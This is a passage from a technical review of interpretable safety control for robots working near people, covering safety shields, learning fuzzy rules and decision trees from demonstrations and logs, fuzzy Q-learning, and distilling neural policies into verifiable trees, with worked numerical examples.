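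Marzi's learner triggered an average of 0.5 safety stops per job, compared with 19.8 for a learner that had no penalty for coming close to the person. But its average job took 26.7 minutes instead of 24.3, or about 7.5 extra seconds for each stop avoided. The training reward partly explains the extra time. Coming too close ended the episode and deducted 10 points, while finishing the whole job earned a bonus of 15. The reward therefore strongly favored waiting, even when a brief stop would have wasted less time.

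Marzi argues that the smoother work is worth the delay because the robot is more predictable for the person beside it. That is plausible, but no people took part in the experiment. The simulated person was a moving box whose current goal the learner always knew. On a real robot, a program would have to infer the goal from the person's movements and would sometimes get it wrong.

### What a shield costs

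Most shields intervene only when the robot is about to do something unsafe, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This interferes with the policy as little as possible, but makes the robot brake at the last moment. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff warn that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the robot, which then needs time to get moving again. A designer could reduce sudden braking by adding a rule that slows the robot before it reaches the shield's limit.

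The learner can also come to rely on the shield. Suppose the network proposes full speed beside a person, the shield slows the robot, and the robot arrives safely. If the program credits the good outcome to the network's proposal, the network learns that full speed beside people works well. This does no harm while the shield is running, but the network would be dangerous without it.

A common remedy is to subtract points whenever the shield intervenes. For Krasowski and colleagues' simulated drone, this produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It worked badly when Thumm and colleagues tried it on a small simulated robot that had to reach buttons among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 points did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the learner put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance on the task dropped sharply. The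 right penalty evidently depends on the task, so the designer may have to train the robot several times to find it.

Over-caution is harder to fix because the safety proof depends on it. The shield has to treat a person standing still with their back to the robot as if they could move towards it at 1.6 m/s at any moment, so the shield blocks many actions that would have been safe.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained inside such a filter can still find the best safe policy, provided the filter prevents every violation and is no stricter than necessary. Real shields are usually stricter than that because they overestimate where people and robots could be. The best policy the learner can find may then be slower than the best safe one.

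*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a badly designed shield can make the learner itself too conservative, because the learner never experiences some situations. The survey suggests using the shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the policy becomes safe. That could work in a simulator, but near real people the safety proof would no longer hold once the shield was lifted.

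### What an engineer can explain afterwards

When a shield intervenes, the program can record the reason. In the earlier example, the log might contain the person's distance (0.81 m), the speed limit (0.5 m/s), the network's command (0.8 m/s) and the result, which was that the robot stopped. An engineer can check this decision with the separation formula. SARA shield's reasons are longer because they involve many parts of the robot and the body, but the program could still report which robot part might have touched which body part and whether the person could have been trapped.

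The log doesn't show why the network output a speed of 0.8 m/s. The network may have failed to respond to the person, or it may have learned that the shield would brake. If the shield intervenes in 2% of decisions, the log gives no reason for the other 98% except that they passed the check. Those decisions could include driving needlessly close to people at a permitted speed.

Still, the interventions can help engineers find faults in the network. If most of them happen when people approach from the left, engineers know to add such situations to the training. An action mask hides this information because it removes forbidden actions before the network chooses. Engineers can recover it by recording which action the network would have chosen without the mask.

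An engineer has less to explain when the learner only chooses tasks, because the readable rule accounts for every change of speed near a person. The engineer may still be unable to explain why the learner chose a particular box, but if the robot hits someone, investigators will mainly want to know how fast it was moving and why.

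## Can readable safety rules be learned from data?

Engineers wrote nearly all the safety rules described so far by hand. Iucci objected to the work this takes, and *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) describes specifying a complete and consistent set of rules as demanding, even for an expert who can put the knowledge into words. Robots record thousands of decisions a day, and these recordings are a natural source of rules. But in 2025, *Application of Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Robot Control* still listed the lack of in-depth research on generating fuzzy rules automatically as an open problem for robots that work beside people.

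Learning a rule can mean several things, depending on how much people supply in advance:

| Task | What people supply | What the data settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | complete rules | the numbers in them, such as where "near" ends |
| Choosing conclusions | the conditions of every rule | the speed scale that goes with each set of conditions |
| Finding conditions | a list of measurable quantities | which quantities matter, and at what values |

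A tuned rule keeps its author's wording, so a reviewer knows what it was for. If the conditions were learned from data, there is no author to ask, and the reviewer has to work out whether the rule reflects a real hazard or a coincidence in the recordings.

### Tuning the numbers in a rule

Suppose an engineer has written the four example rules and has recordings of an experienced operator steering the robot past people by remote control. Each record contains the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot's speed and the speed scale that the operator chose. An **adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system** (ANFIS), which Jyh-Shing Roger Jang introduced in 1993, adjusts the numbers in Takagi-Sugeno rules until their output comes close to such recorded choices. It alternates between two steps:

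1. The program holds the membership functions still. Each rule's share of the total weight is then fixed for every record, so the output depends linearly on the constants in the rules' outcomes, and the program can calculate the constants that give the smallest total squared error.
2. It holds the constants still and moves the membership functions slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

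Nothing in these steps prevents a rule's meaning from changing. At 0.39 m and 0.35 m/s, the four rules gave a speed scale of 0.34. If the operator chose 0.2 there, the output is 0.14 too high. Some versions of the method also correct the constants in small steps. With a step size of 0.5, each constant falls by 0.5 × 0.14 × the rule's share. The stop rule has a share of 0.525, so its speed scale drops from 0 to about −0.04, and the rule now reverses the robot instead of stopping it. The designer can prevent this by forbidding negative scales or locking the stop rule before tuning starts.

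The squared error also penalizes driving too fast and driving too slowly equally. If the operator stopped in half of the records for some situation and used a scale of 0.8 in the other half, the best constant is 0.4, which the operator never chose. Weighting errors on the fast side nine times as heavily lowers the constant to 0.08. The designer has to choose that weight, so the rules still depend on the designer's safety judgement even when every number in them is learned from data.

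According to *Application of Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Robot Control*, the literature does not always quantify how much ANFIS improves on an ordinary Mamdani system. For a robot near people, researchers would also need to report whether the remaining errors make it move too fast or too slowly.

### Filling in the conclusions from examples

In 1992, Li-Xin Wang and Jerry Mendel published a simple way to get the conclusions from recordings as well. *A Neuro-Fuzzy Model of Time-Varying Decision Boundaries* (2016) sets out the procedure in three steps:

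1. The designer chooses how many labels each input and output has, and spaces their membership functions evenly over the range of values.
2. The program turns every record into a rule, so 10,000 records give 10,000 rules.
3. Many of these rules have the same conditions but different conclusions. Among them, the program keeps the one with the highest degree of certainty.

To turn a record into a rule, the program gives each number the label that fits it best. The certainty of the rule is the product of the degrees to which those labels fit. Here are two records, with the labels from the four-rule example and outcome labels that peak at speed scales of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2:

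| Distance | Robot's speed | Operator's speed scale | Resulting rule | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.1 | near and fast: 0 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| 0.33 m | 0.38 m/s | 0.8 | near and fast: 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 |

The program keeps the second rule, so the robot hardly slows down for a nearby obstacle. It would do so even if there were a hundred records like the first and the second came from a single moment when the operator looked away, because it compares how well records fit the labels, not how many there are. Wang and Mendel addressed this by having an expert rate each record and multiplying the certainty by the rating, but this requires someone to review the records. Keeping the most cautious conclusion would be safer, but a single needless stop in the records would then make the robot stop in every similar situation.

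*Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) points out a further limit. The method finds a pattern only if a single record directly expresses it. Suppose a pillar blocked part of the operator's view, so the operator slowed down at 0.5 m for people on the left and at 0.3 m for people on the right. No single record would look wrong, and the difference would show up only across many records.

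Recordings also leave out some situations, and in those perhaps no learned rule fires. *The Impact of Sampling and Rule Set Size on Generated Fuzzy Inference* (2021), which predicts the size of software from 70 observations, measures **coverage**, the share of new cases for which at least one learned rule fires. This measure would be just as useful for robots. If the warehouse learner's 17 inputs had three labels each, eight hours of driving at ten decisions a second would produce at most 0.2% of the possible combinations.

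Designers can use these methods one after the other. *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms* produces the rules with the Wang-Mendel procedure, then tunes their membership functions with gradient descent. A reviewer has to look at the tuning to learn why "near" ends at 0.7 m, and at the records to learn why a speed scale is 0.8.

### Finding the conditions in demonstrations and logs

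Wang-Mendel rules use every input and only the labels the designer defined. A decision tree selects which inputs to use and sets the thresholds where they best separate the records.

Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. For ten records in which the operator stopped four times and drove on six times, it is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. If the question "is the distance below 0.5 m?" puts all four stops and one of the other records on one side, that side has an impurity of 0.32 and the other has 0, for an average of 0.16 over all ten records. The program tries every input and threshold, keeps the question with the lowest average, and repeats the process on each side. Every path from the top of the finished tree to a final answer is an IF-THEN rule.

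*Detekcja upadku i wybranych akcji na sekwencjach obrazów cyfrowych* (2017), a Polish work on detecting falls in video, lists decision trees among the most common ways of extracting fuzzy rules from data, along with the Wang-Mendel method, clustering and genetic algorithms. In robotics, researchers often convert the tree again, into a **behaviour tree**, a diagram of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly from left to right.

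Örebro University's *Humans need to understand* describes four projects in Sweden on robots that people can understand and correct. All four researchers work for large industrial companies. Simona Gugliermo of the truck maker Scania used logs to learn behaviour trees, and David Cáceres Domínguez used human demonstrations.

*Extracting Planning Domains from Execution Traces* (Gugliermo, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of such a tree. If the robot is at the charging station, it charges. Otherwise, if the battery is above 10%, it does nothing. Otherwise, it drives to the station and charges. The order of the branches matters as much as their wording, because swapping the first two would make the robot stop charging as soon as the battery passed 10%. If a tree also contained "if a person is near, stop", that branch would have to come first, and a reviewer could see at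 once whether it did.

Their method fits a decision tree to pairs of situations and actions, then simplifies its logic with a technique from circuit design. They tested it in a simulated logistics site, where a battery-powered vehicle carried material from two loading areas to a depot. The learned trees behaved correctly in all 200 simulations. An earlier method by Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues (2022) produces several candidate trees, pruned to different degrees, from which the user must choose. When the testers chose the tree that delivered the most material, it behaved correctly in 62.5% of simulations, compared with 72% for the unpruned tree.

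Pruning a tree removes branches that contribute little to its fit, which could include rarely used branches that the robot needs, such as the trip to the charger or an emergency stop. Gugliermo and colleagues added noise to the logs and report that their method generalises and discards outliers as long as the signal is more than five times as strong as the noise. This is an advantage for deliveries, but if the vehicle braked hard for a person only twice in a month of logs, the method might discard those two records as outliers too.

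"Correct" in this experiment meant that the vehicle could carry out its policy for the whole simulation, so the results don't show whether it would be safe for people in its way.

### A task learned in under a minute

*Beyond Predefined Actions* (Cáceres Domínguez, Schaffernicht and Stoyanov, 2025) describes a method that learns the movements as well as the rules from demonstrations. A person scooped up a tennis ball with a shovel and put it down at station 1, or at station 2 if station 1 was occupied. In a third demonstration, the person moved the ball around an obstacle in front of station 1. A camera recorded the shovel's path.

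The program fits a flexible curve to the recorded path. If the curve deviates too much from the path, the program cuts the path in half and fits a curve to each half, repeating this until every piece fits. Each piece becomes an action, and a decision tree then learns when to use which action. The whole process took about half a minute per demonstration.

The robot arm repeated each of the three operations 25 times. It succeeded in 84% of trials of the first and in all trials of the other two. In the four failures, the ball bounced off the edge of the station because the shovel was too close to horizontal, which the researchers attributed to errors in the camera's measurements. The rule for choosing the station was right in those trials, but the movement it called for was slightly off, and nobody could have found this by reading the tree.

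The researchers then had the program learn a new tree from the pooled data of all three operations. To test it, they changed the situation while the arm was scooping up the ball, for example by occupying station 1. The arm switched to the right operation in 59 of 60 trials. They didn't test changes at later stages, where the arm could only have stopped. They also added a branch by hand that makes the arm sweep the table if the ball falls off, and it worked in all 20 trials. Editing a trained neural network this way would have been much harder.

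But the tree could only test four conditions, all of which the researchers had chosen: whether the start, station 1 and station 2 were occupied, and whether there was an obstacle. The sweeping branch needed a fifth, whether the ball was on the shovel, and somebody had to attach a marker to the blade to measure it. If a person had leaned into the workspace, no branch could have handled it, because no condition covered the presence of a person. The actions are also less readable than the conditions. Cáceres Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that the pieces of movement don't correspond to intuitive labels, so a reader who sees "if station 1 is free, carry out movement 2" has to watch the robot to learn what movement 2 is.

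### Learning from simulated failures

Demonstrations mostly show things going well. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) looked for failures instead. In their simulation, a robot arm sorts objects on a conveyor belt next to a person, and a neural network detects the person's hands in camera images. An optimisation program varies conditions such as the lighting and belt speed to find runs in which the person and the robot come too close.

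In one such run, the program raised the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. The arm moved faster, so it had to keep a greater distance. At the same time, one of the person's hands was very close to the arm and partly outside the camera's view.

The researchers label each run as compliant or non-compliant with the required distance and fit a decision tree to the labels. They then read rules off the paths that lead to non-compliance. In their example, an illuminance below 100 lux makes a violation very likely. Engineers can then install better lighting or collect more training images for the conditions in which the network fails.

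These rules explain failures and don't control the robot, but an engineer could easily turn one into a control rule such as "if it is darker than 100 lux, stop." This would help with a hazard for which Lettera found no measure, because a program that fails to detect a person in the dark can still detect that it is dark.

The percentages in such a tree may overstate the real risk, because the optimisation program is designed to search for violations. If 80% of the runs in some branch are non-compliant, the risk in a real factory under those conditions could be much lower. To estimate it, the engineers would have to draw new runs at random from conditions as they occur in the factory. Errors in the simulator also carry over into the rules. If the simulated person never wears dark gloves, the tree cannot contain a rule about gloves.

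*FLoRA* (2025) instead uses recorded driving to learn rules for scoring a self-driving car's candidate plans. The rules are written in temporal logic, which can express conditions over a stretch of time, such as "the gap to the car ahead always stays above two seconds". A comparable rule for the warehouse robot could reject a planned path before the robot set off, which a rule about the present distance can't do.

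### Fuzzy Q-learning

A robot can also choose the conclusions of its rules by trial and error, without an operator to copy. In **fuzzy Q-learning**, the designer writes the conditions and gives each rule a list of candidate speed scales, such as 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Every candidate has its own value q. When several rules fire, each one picks a candidate, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one. The robot uses the average of the picks, weighted by the rules' shares φ, and the estimated value of that decision is

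Q = Σ φᵢqᵢ

After the robot has acted, the program compares this estimate with the reward r plus the discounted value V of the new situation, and corrects each pick according to its rule's share:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + α φᵢ (r + γV − Q)

Suppose the "near" rule has a share of 0.7 and its pick has a value of 2, while the "far" rule has a share of 0.3 and its pick has a value of 4. Then Q = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. The robot gets too close to someone and receives a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of 3 for the new situation, the decision was worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the estimate was 0.9 too high. With a step size α of 0.5, the corrections are:

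| Rule | Share | Old value | Correction | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.315 | 1.685 |
| far | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.135 | 3.865 |

The correction can fall mostly on the wrong rule. If the speed scale was 0 for "near" and 1.2 for "far", the robot moved at 0.36 of its commanded speed, and it got too close because of the 1.2. But the 0 loses more than twice as many points, because its rule had the larger share. The learner can correct this only by trying other combinations and finding that 0 for "near" does better with a lower speed scale for "far".

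A fuzzy Q-learner stores far less than a deep Q-network. Four rules with four candidates each need only 16 values. After training, an engineer can read off the best candidate for each rule as an ordinary rule base. Qing and colleagues note that value-based methods such as deep Q-networks only suit problems with a few separate actions. Fuzzy Q-learning partly avoids this restriction because the weighted average can produce any speed scale between the candidates.

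Readable rules also make mistakes in the reward easier to find. Iucci's reward favoured speeds just above 0.2 m/s in the warning zone. A fuzzy Q-learner trained on it might learn the rule "if the obstacle is in the warning zone and the robot is slow, speed up", which a reviewer would question immediately. However, the printed rule base doesn't show how well each rule has been tested. A rule that never fired during training still has its starting values, but its conclusion looks as definite as any other. The program should therefore print how often it tried each candidate.

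### Searching for a whole policy

Fuzzy Q-learning corrects values after every step. Another approach measures how well the complete rule base performs over whole journeys and searches for a better one.

Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, learn fuzzy rules for industrial systems on which a learner mustn't experiment. They train a model of the system on existing data, then test candidate rule bases in the model. A **particle swarm** searches for good rule bases. Each particle is a list of all the numbers in a rule base. It moves through the possible values with a velocity that combines its previous movement, a pull towards the best values it has found so far, and a pull towards the best its neighbours have found.

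Suppose a particle represents a single number, such as the distance at which "near" ends. It is at 0.6 m and last moved by 0.02 m. The best value it has found is 0.7 m, and the best its neighbours have found is 0.9 m. If it repeats 70% of its last movement and adds half the distance to each of these best values, it moves by 0.014 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.214 m, to about 0.81 m. The method needs no gradients, so the designer can score rule bases by anything the simulation can measure, including the number of collisions.

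The swarm found small, well-performing rule bases for three standard test problems: a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart. But it only tuned the rules' parameters, because people had fixed the number of rules beforehand. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018) used **genetic programming** to change the structure too. The program starts with random formulas or rule bases, keeps the better ones, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. Designers usually penalise length, because the search otherwise tends to produce expressions too long to read. One version evolves algebraic formulas for the action. Another evolves fuzzy rules, choosing the inputs, the number of rules and all their parameters together.

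In one set of tests on formulas, searching directly for good performance worked better than searching for a formula that imitates a good but unreadable policy. *Learning Behavior Trees for Collaborative Robotics* applies genetic programming to behaviour trees for robots that drive and handle objects.

For safety, the weak point of this approach is the model used to score the candidate rule bases. If the existing data contain no collisions, the model has not learned to predict them. A rule base that steers the robot close to people may then score well because it saves time and the model predicts no harm. The search makes this worse because, among thousands of candidates, it will find those whose scores benefit from the model's errors. A reviewer can at least read the selected rules and notice that they ignore distance.

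### Training decision trees by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally improves a policy through many tiny changes to its parameters. This is hard with a decision tree, because moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 m usually changes no decision in the training data and so gives no indication of whether the change helped. Earlier methods trained a tree with gradual transitions and replaced them with sharp thresholds at the end, which often made the tree perform much worse. Recent methods keep the thresholds sharp throughout training.

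Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly grow a new tree that shifts the robot's decisions towards more reward. Their trees were competitive with trees that imitate a trained network. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, use sharp thresholds for decisions and an approximate gradient for learning. Their tree and a neural network both reached the maximum of 500 points on the pole-balancing task. On the simulated moon landing, where 200 points count as solving the task, the network scored above 200 while the tree averaged below zero.

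Choosing a speed scale is probably closer in difficulty to balancing a pole than to landing on the moon, but the inputs matter as much as the task. A decision tree tests one quantity at a time. The protective separation distance depends on the robot's speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is a curve, and a tree that receives only distance and speed can only approximate the curve with a series of thresholds. If the designer subtracts the required distance from the measured one and gives the tree the resulting margin, the tree only needs to test whether the margin is below zero, so much of its readability comes from an input that a person designed.

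### Rules written by a language model

A language model can draft a safety rule in seconds, and its training data include far more accident reports and safety advice than any engineer has read. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use models to write **constitutions** for robots, which are lists of rules in ordinary language derived from real-world data. They also built a benchmark of undesirable situations, partly from hospital injury reports. An automatic process amends the rules to make them less crude. For instance, "never move a knife towards a person" might gain an exception for handing it over handle first.

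With the best generated constitution, answers matched people's preferences in 84.3% of the benchmark's cases, more than with human-written constitutions or none, but roughly one in six was still wrong. The benchmark tests decisions about what a robot should do, such as whether to put a hot pan within a child's reach, and not whether the robot brakes in time.

A robot that follows a constitution does not have a white-box policy, even though anybody can read the constitution. With the four fuzzy rules, a reader can calculate the robot's speed scale from the distance and the speed. With a constitution, a neural network receives the text and a description or picture of the scene, then determines whether a rule applies, how to resolve a conflict between two rules, and what to do, none of which the reader can calculate. Replacing the network with a newer version could change the robot's behaviour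 even if the text stayed the same, and the robot could also break a rule that its constitution states clearly.

Moon and Cohen describe behaviour trees that combine readable rules with a learned model. Behaviour trees are hard to use with camera images, because somebody has to define a condition such as "the table is cluttered" in terms of pixels. A large model can instead be asked in ordinary language whether the table is cluttered, though it needs too much computing power for many applications. The order of the conditions and actions stays readable, but a network determines whether each condition is met.

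A language model can also write rules for an ordinary program to carry out. For example, it might draft "if the person is near and the robot is fast, then the speed scale is 0". If an engineer defines the labels, checks the rule and installs it, the result is as much a white box as a rule base written by hand. The engineer has to check the draft against the actual standard, because a language model can produce a plausible limit, such as 0.5 m, that appears in no standard.

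### Why accidents are hard to learn from

Every method above needs examples, and the examples that matter most for safety are the rarest. If one journey in 1,000 ends in an injury, a decision tree that always predicts "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. The designer can correct for this by counting each injury as much as 1,000 safe journeys, but this adds no new examples of injuries. Suppose the log contains only five injuries and records 50 irrelevant yes-or-no details about each journey, such as whether the shift began on an even-numbered day, each of which is true half the time. Each detail has a 1 in 16 chance of being the same for all five injuries. About three of the 50 will therefore seem to be connected with every injury, and the tree may include one of them as a rule.

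Near misses are far more common than injuries, so engineers can use them in place of injury data, for example by counting every moment when a person was closer than the protective separation distance. This works if injuries develop out of near misses that the robot can measure. It fails when the sensors fail to detect a person, because the log then contains neither a near miss nor a reason for the contact. A simulator always has the person's true position, which is a good reason to combine logs with simulated failures.

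Rare harm also makes the finished rules hard to test. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without an accident, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / n

To show that a robot's accident rate is below one in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without an accident. One robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take nine months. A single accident in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the engineers change a rule, they can't simply count the earlier hours as evidence for the new version.

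The same arithmetic gave three million hours for performance level d in ISO 13849, but that figure was for hardware failures, whose rate designers can establish without such a long test. Manufacturers don't publish failure rates for errors in a rule. A rule that specifies the wrong distance fails every time it applies, even if the hardware works perfectly, so engineers need separate evidence that the rule is right.

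Even three million hours may hardly test a particular rule. If somebody stepped out from behind a shelf into the robot's path only 30 times in that period and nobody was hurt, the chance of an injury the next time could still be almost 10%.

Readable rules avoid part of this problem because an engineer can check them by calculation. Suppose a program has learned from a year of accident-free recordings that the speed scale should be 0.4 when a person is closer than 0.5 m. With a command of 0.5 m/s, the robot then moves at 0.2 m/s. For the robot in the separation-distance example, the formula requires a separation of 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2² ≈ 0.60 m at that speed, so the learned rule is unsafe. The recordings may have contained no accidents only because nobody walked quickly towards the robot.

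## Can a trained network be turned into rules that can be checked?

**Distillation** means training a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a small fuzzy rule base, to imitate a network that has already learned the task by reinforcement. The extra step can be worthwhile because trees and rules are hard to train by reinforcement directly, and the tree trained directly on the simulated moon landing averaged below zero. An engineer can read the copy or use a program to prove that it is safe. The proof does not cover the original network, so it protects people only if the copy controls the robot.

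### Why recordings of the network are not enough

The obvious method is to record every state and action while the network drives the robot and fit a tree to the records, but these leave out states the network avoids. Suppose the network always starts braking when a person is 1 m ahead. The recordings then contain no examples of the robot driving fast at 0.6 m from a person. If the tree imitates the network almost perfectly but fails once to brake at 1 m, the robot soon reaches 0.6 m, still driving fast. The tree still outputs an action, but it may come from a branch fitted to fast driving past shelves, in which case the robot keeps going.

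If a copy makes a mistake in 0.1% of decisions, a run of 100 decisions would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But if the first mistake causes every later decision in the run to be wrong, the average is about 5, and in general it grows with the square of the run's length.

An algorithm called DAGGER, described in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), deals with this by letting the copy control the robot. For every state the copy reaches, the program records what the network would have done there and adds this to the earlier records. The copy therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes. However, DAGGER treats all mistakes alike, whether the robot wastes a second in an empty aisle or drives into someone.

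### VIPER, step by step

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which takes the cost of mistakes into account. It repeats four steps:

1. The current tree drives for several runs. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network drives.
2. The program labels every state in these runs with the action that the network would choose, and adds the results to all earlier records.
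3. It draws a new training set from the records, choosing states more often if a wrong action there could cost more.
4. It fits a new tree to this set.

At the end, the program keeps the tree that performed best in tests. For a Q-network, the weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions. Suppose the warehouse robot's Q-values range from 48 to 50 in an empty aisle, and from −160 to 40 when a person is just ahead. The weights are 2 and 200, so the program draws the second state 100 times as often as the first.

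These weights depend on the accuracy of the network's estimates. If the network has never learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there will be close together and VIPER will give the situation little weight. The labels can also be unreliable, because a poorly performing tree can reach states that the network never visited in training. For networks that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities. The weight then reflects how much more probable the network makes one action than another, which may have little to do with the harm a wrong action would do.

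Bastani and colleagues reported these results in 2018:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Performance | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | perfect | the pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | perfect in tests | the tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | perfect | how far five sampled states can change before the action does |
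| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 points, against 4,189 for the network | nothing |

DAGGER needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score on Atari Pong. VIPER's tree is smaller but still amounts to 385 rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through such deep trees, although a computer can always list the conditions behind a decision. So a tree can be easy for a program to check and still be too large for a reviewer to read.

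The simplified Pong tree had a fault that the tests had missed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues found it because their proof failed and produced the ball's path as a counterexample. They added one condition at the top of the tree, ran the proof again and found no further failures. Each check took less than 5 seconds. They could not tell whether the original network had other faults.

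### A network in two to six fuzzy rules

Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, copied deep Q-networks into fuzzy rules. Here too the copy chooses the actions while the network provides the outputs to imitate, but these outputs are Q-values for all the actions. Each rule holds one number per action. For each action, the program averages these numbers, weighted by how strongly each rule fires, and it takes the action with the highest result. To keep the rules readable, the method merges labels that are almost identical and removes conditions that hardly matter.

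Two rules were enough to balance the pole and to drive a weak car up a hill. On the moon-landing task, four rules matched the network in about half of the 50 attempts, and six did so more consistently. When Gevaert and colleagues trained the same kind of rule base directly with reinforcement learning, it failed on all three tasks, even with two or three times as many rules.

The car's two rules depend only on its velocity and amount to pushing in the direction it is already moving. They never use the third action, not pushing, so they disagree with the network wherever it uses that action. Yet they score about as well as the network. Gevaert and colleagues report scores and numbers of rules but not fidelity to the network, and this example shows that fidelity can't be inferred from scores.

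Unlike VIPER, the method doesn't give a disastrous mistake more weight than a moderate one, which is a drawback for a robot near people. This is because its training formula turns the network's Q-values into probabilities. With two actions, a difference of 0.1 between the Q-values gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, but differences of 5 and 200 both give the higher-valued action a probability of practically 100%.

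The averaging can also produce an action that no rule gives the highest value. Suppose one rule values "stop", "slow" and "go" at 10, 8 and 0, and another values them at 0, 8 and 10. If both fire equally, the averages are 5, 8 and 5, so the robot slows down although neither rule values "slow" most. Finally, the moon-landing rules worked best when Gevaert and colleagues left out the two yes-or-no inputs for whether each leg touched the ground. A safety engineer couldn't leave out a yes-or-no input such as whether an obstacle is a person.

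### Mining rules to find a network's weaknesses

An engineer can also extract rules that cover only some of a network's decisions and use them to test it. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) for networks that played Pac-Man or drove on simulated roads. Their program looks for rules that describe what a network does or avoids, and keeps those that are right at least 90% of the time. One rule was that Pac-Man avoids going north if there is a wall to the north.

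The program then applies symmetries that people have specified. A rule that makes sense for north should also hold for east, south and west. Finally, it forces the network to obey the new rules. If the score rises significantly, the network had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its mirror image or rotation.

Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness in this way, depending on the environment. With a significance threshold of 5%, some of these results may be due to chance. In three of the five driving environments, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the symmetries did, though the symmetries did better elsewhere and made the weaknesses easier to explain. Combining the useful rules raised the average score in one driving environment from 48 to 194, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74.

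The warehouse robot would suit this test because Iucci's printed reward function mistakenly treats obstacles on the left and right differently, and the network may have learned to do the same. An engineer could mine a rule such as "if a person is close on the left, stop", mirror it and see whether the robot has fewer collisions. The test would have to count collisions instead of reward, because a faulty reward might penalise the correction.

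### What can be proved about a tree

The simplest property to prove is that no rule commands too high a speed near a person. Each final branch of a tree covers a range of values for each input and gives one command. Suppose a branch commands 0.5 m/s whenever a person is between 0.7 and 1.0 m away. The robot in the separation-distance example needs 0.81 m at that speed, so the branch is unsafe between 0.7 and 0.81 m. A program can check the whole tree with one such comparison per branch.

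Fuzzy rules take more work to check because several can fire at once. The speed scale in a region can't exceed the largest scale of the rules that fire there. With bell-shaped membership functions, however, every rule fires in every region, so the program also has to calculate limits on the firing strengths.

To prove that the robot stays safe over time, the program also needs a model of how the robot and the person move. **Reachability analysis** then follows all possible runs at once. Suppose the person is between 1.00 and 1.10 m away and approaches at anything from 0 to 1.6 m/s. The tree commands 0.5 m/s below 1.05 m and 0.8 m/s from there on, and the robot reaches these speeds immediately. The program splits the range at the tree's threshold and moves each part forward by 0.1 s:

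| Distance now | Command | Distance 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.05 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.79 to 1.00 m |
| 1.05 to 1.10 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.81 to 1.02 m |

The program then splits the new ranges at the tree's thresholds and repeats the calculation. If no range reaches 0 while the robot is moving, the robot is safe for as many steps as the program has followed. With several quantities, the program usually has to enclose the possible states in a simpler shape, such as a box, which also contains states the robot can't reach. A proof of safety is still valid, but the proof can fail even when the robot is safe.

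In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used this method to revisit the pole-balancing task, for which Bastani and colleagues had proved safety over only ten steps. They extracted 21 new trees with VIPER and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. No proof succeeded, and simulation found actual failures in 20 of the trees. One tree had an almost perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. The results don't show whether the failures came from the original network or from copying it into trees.

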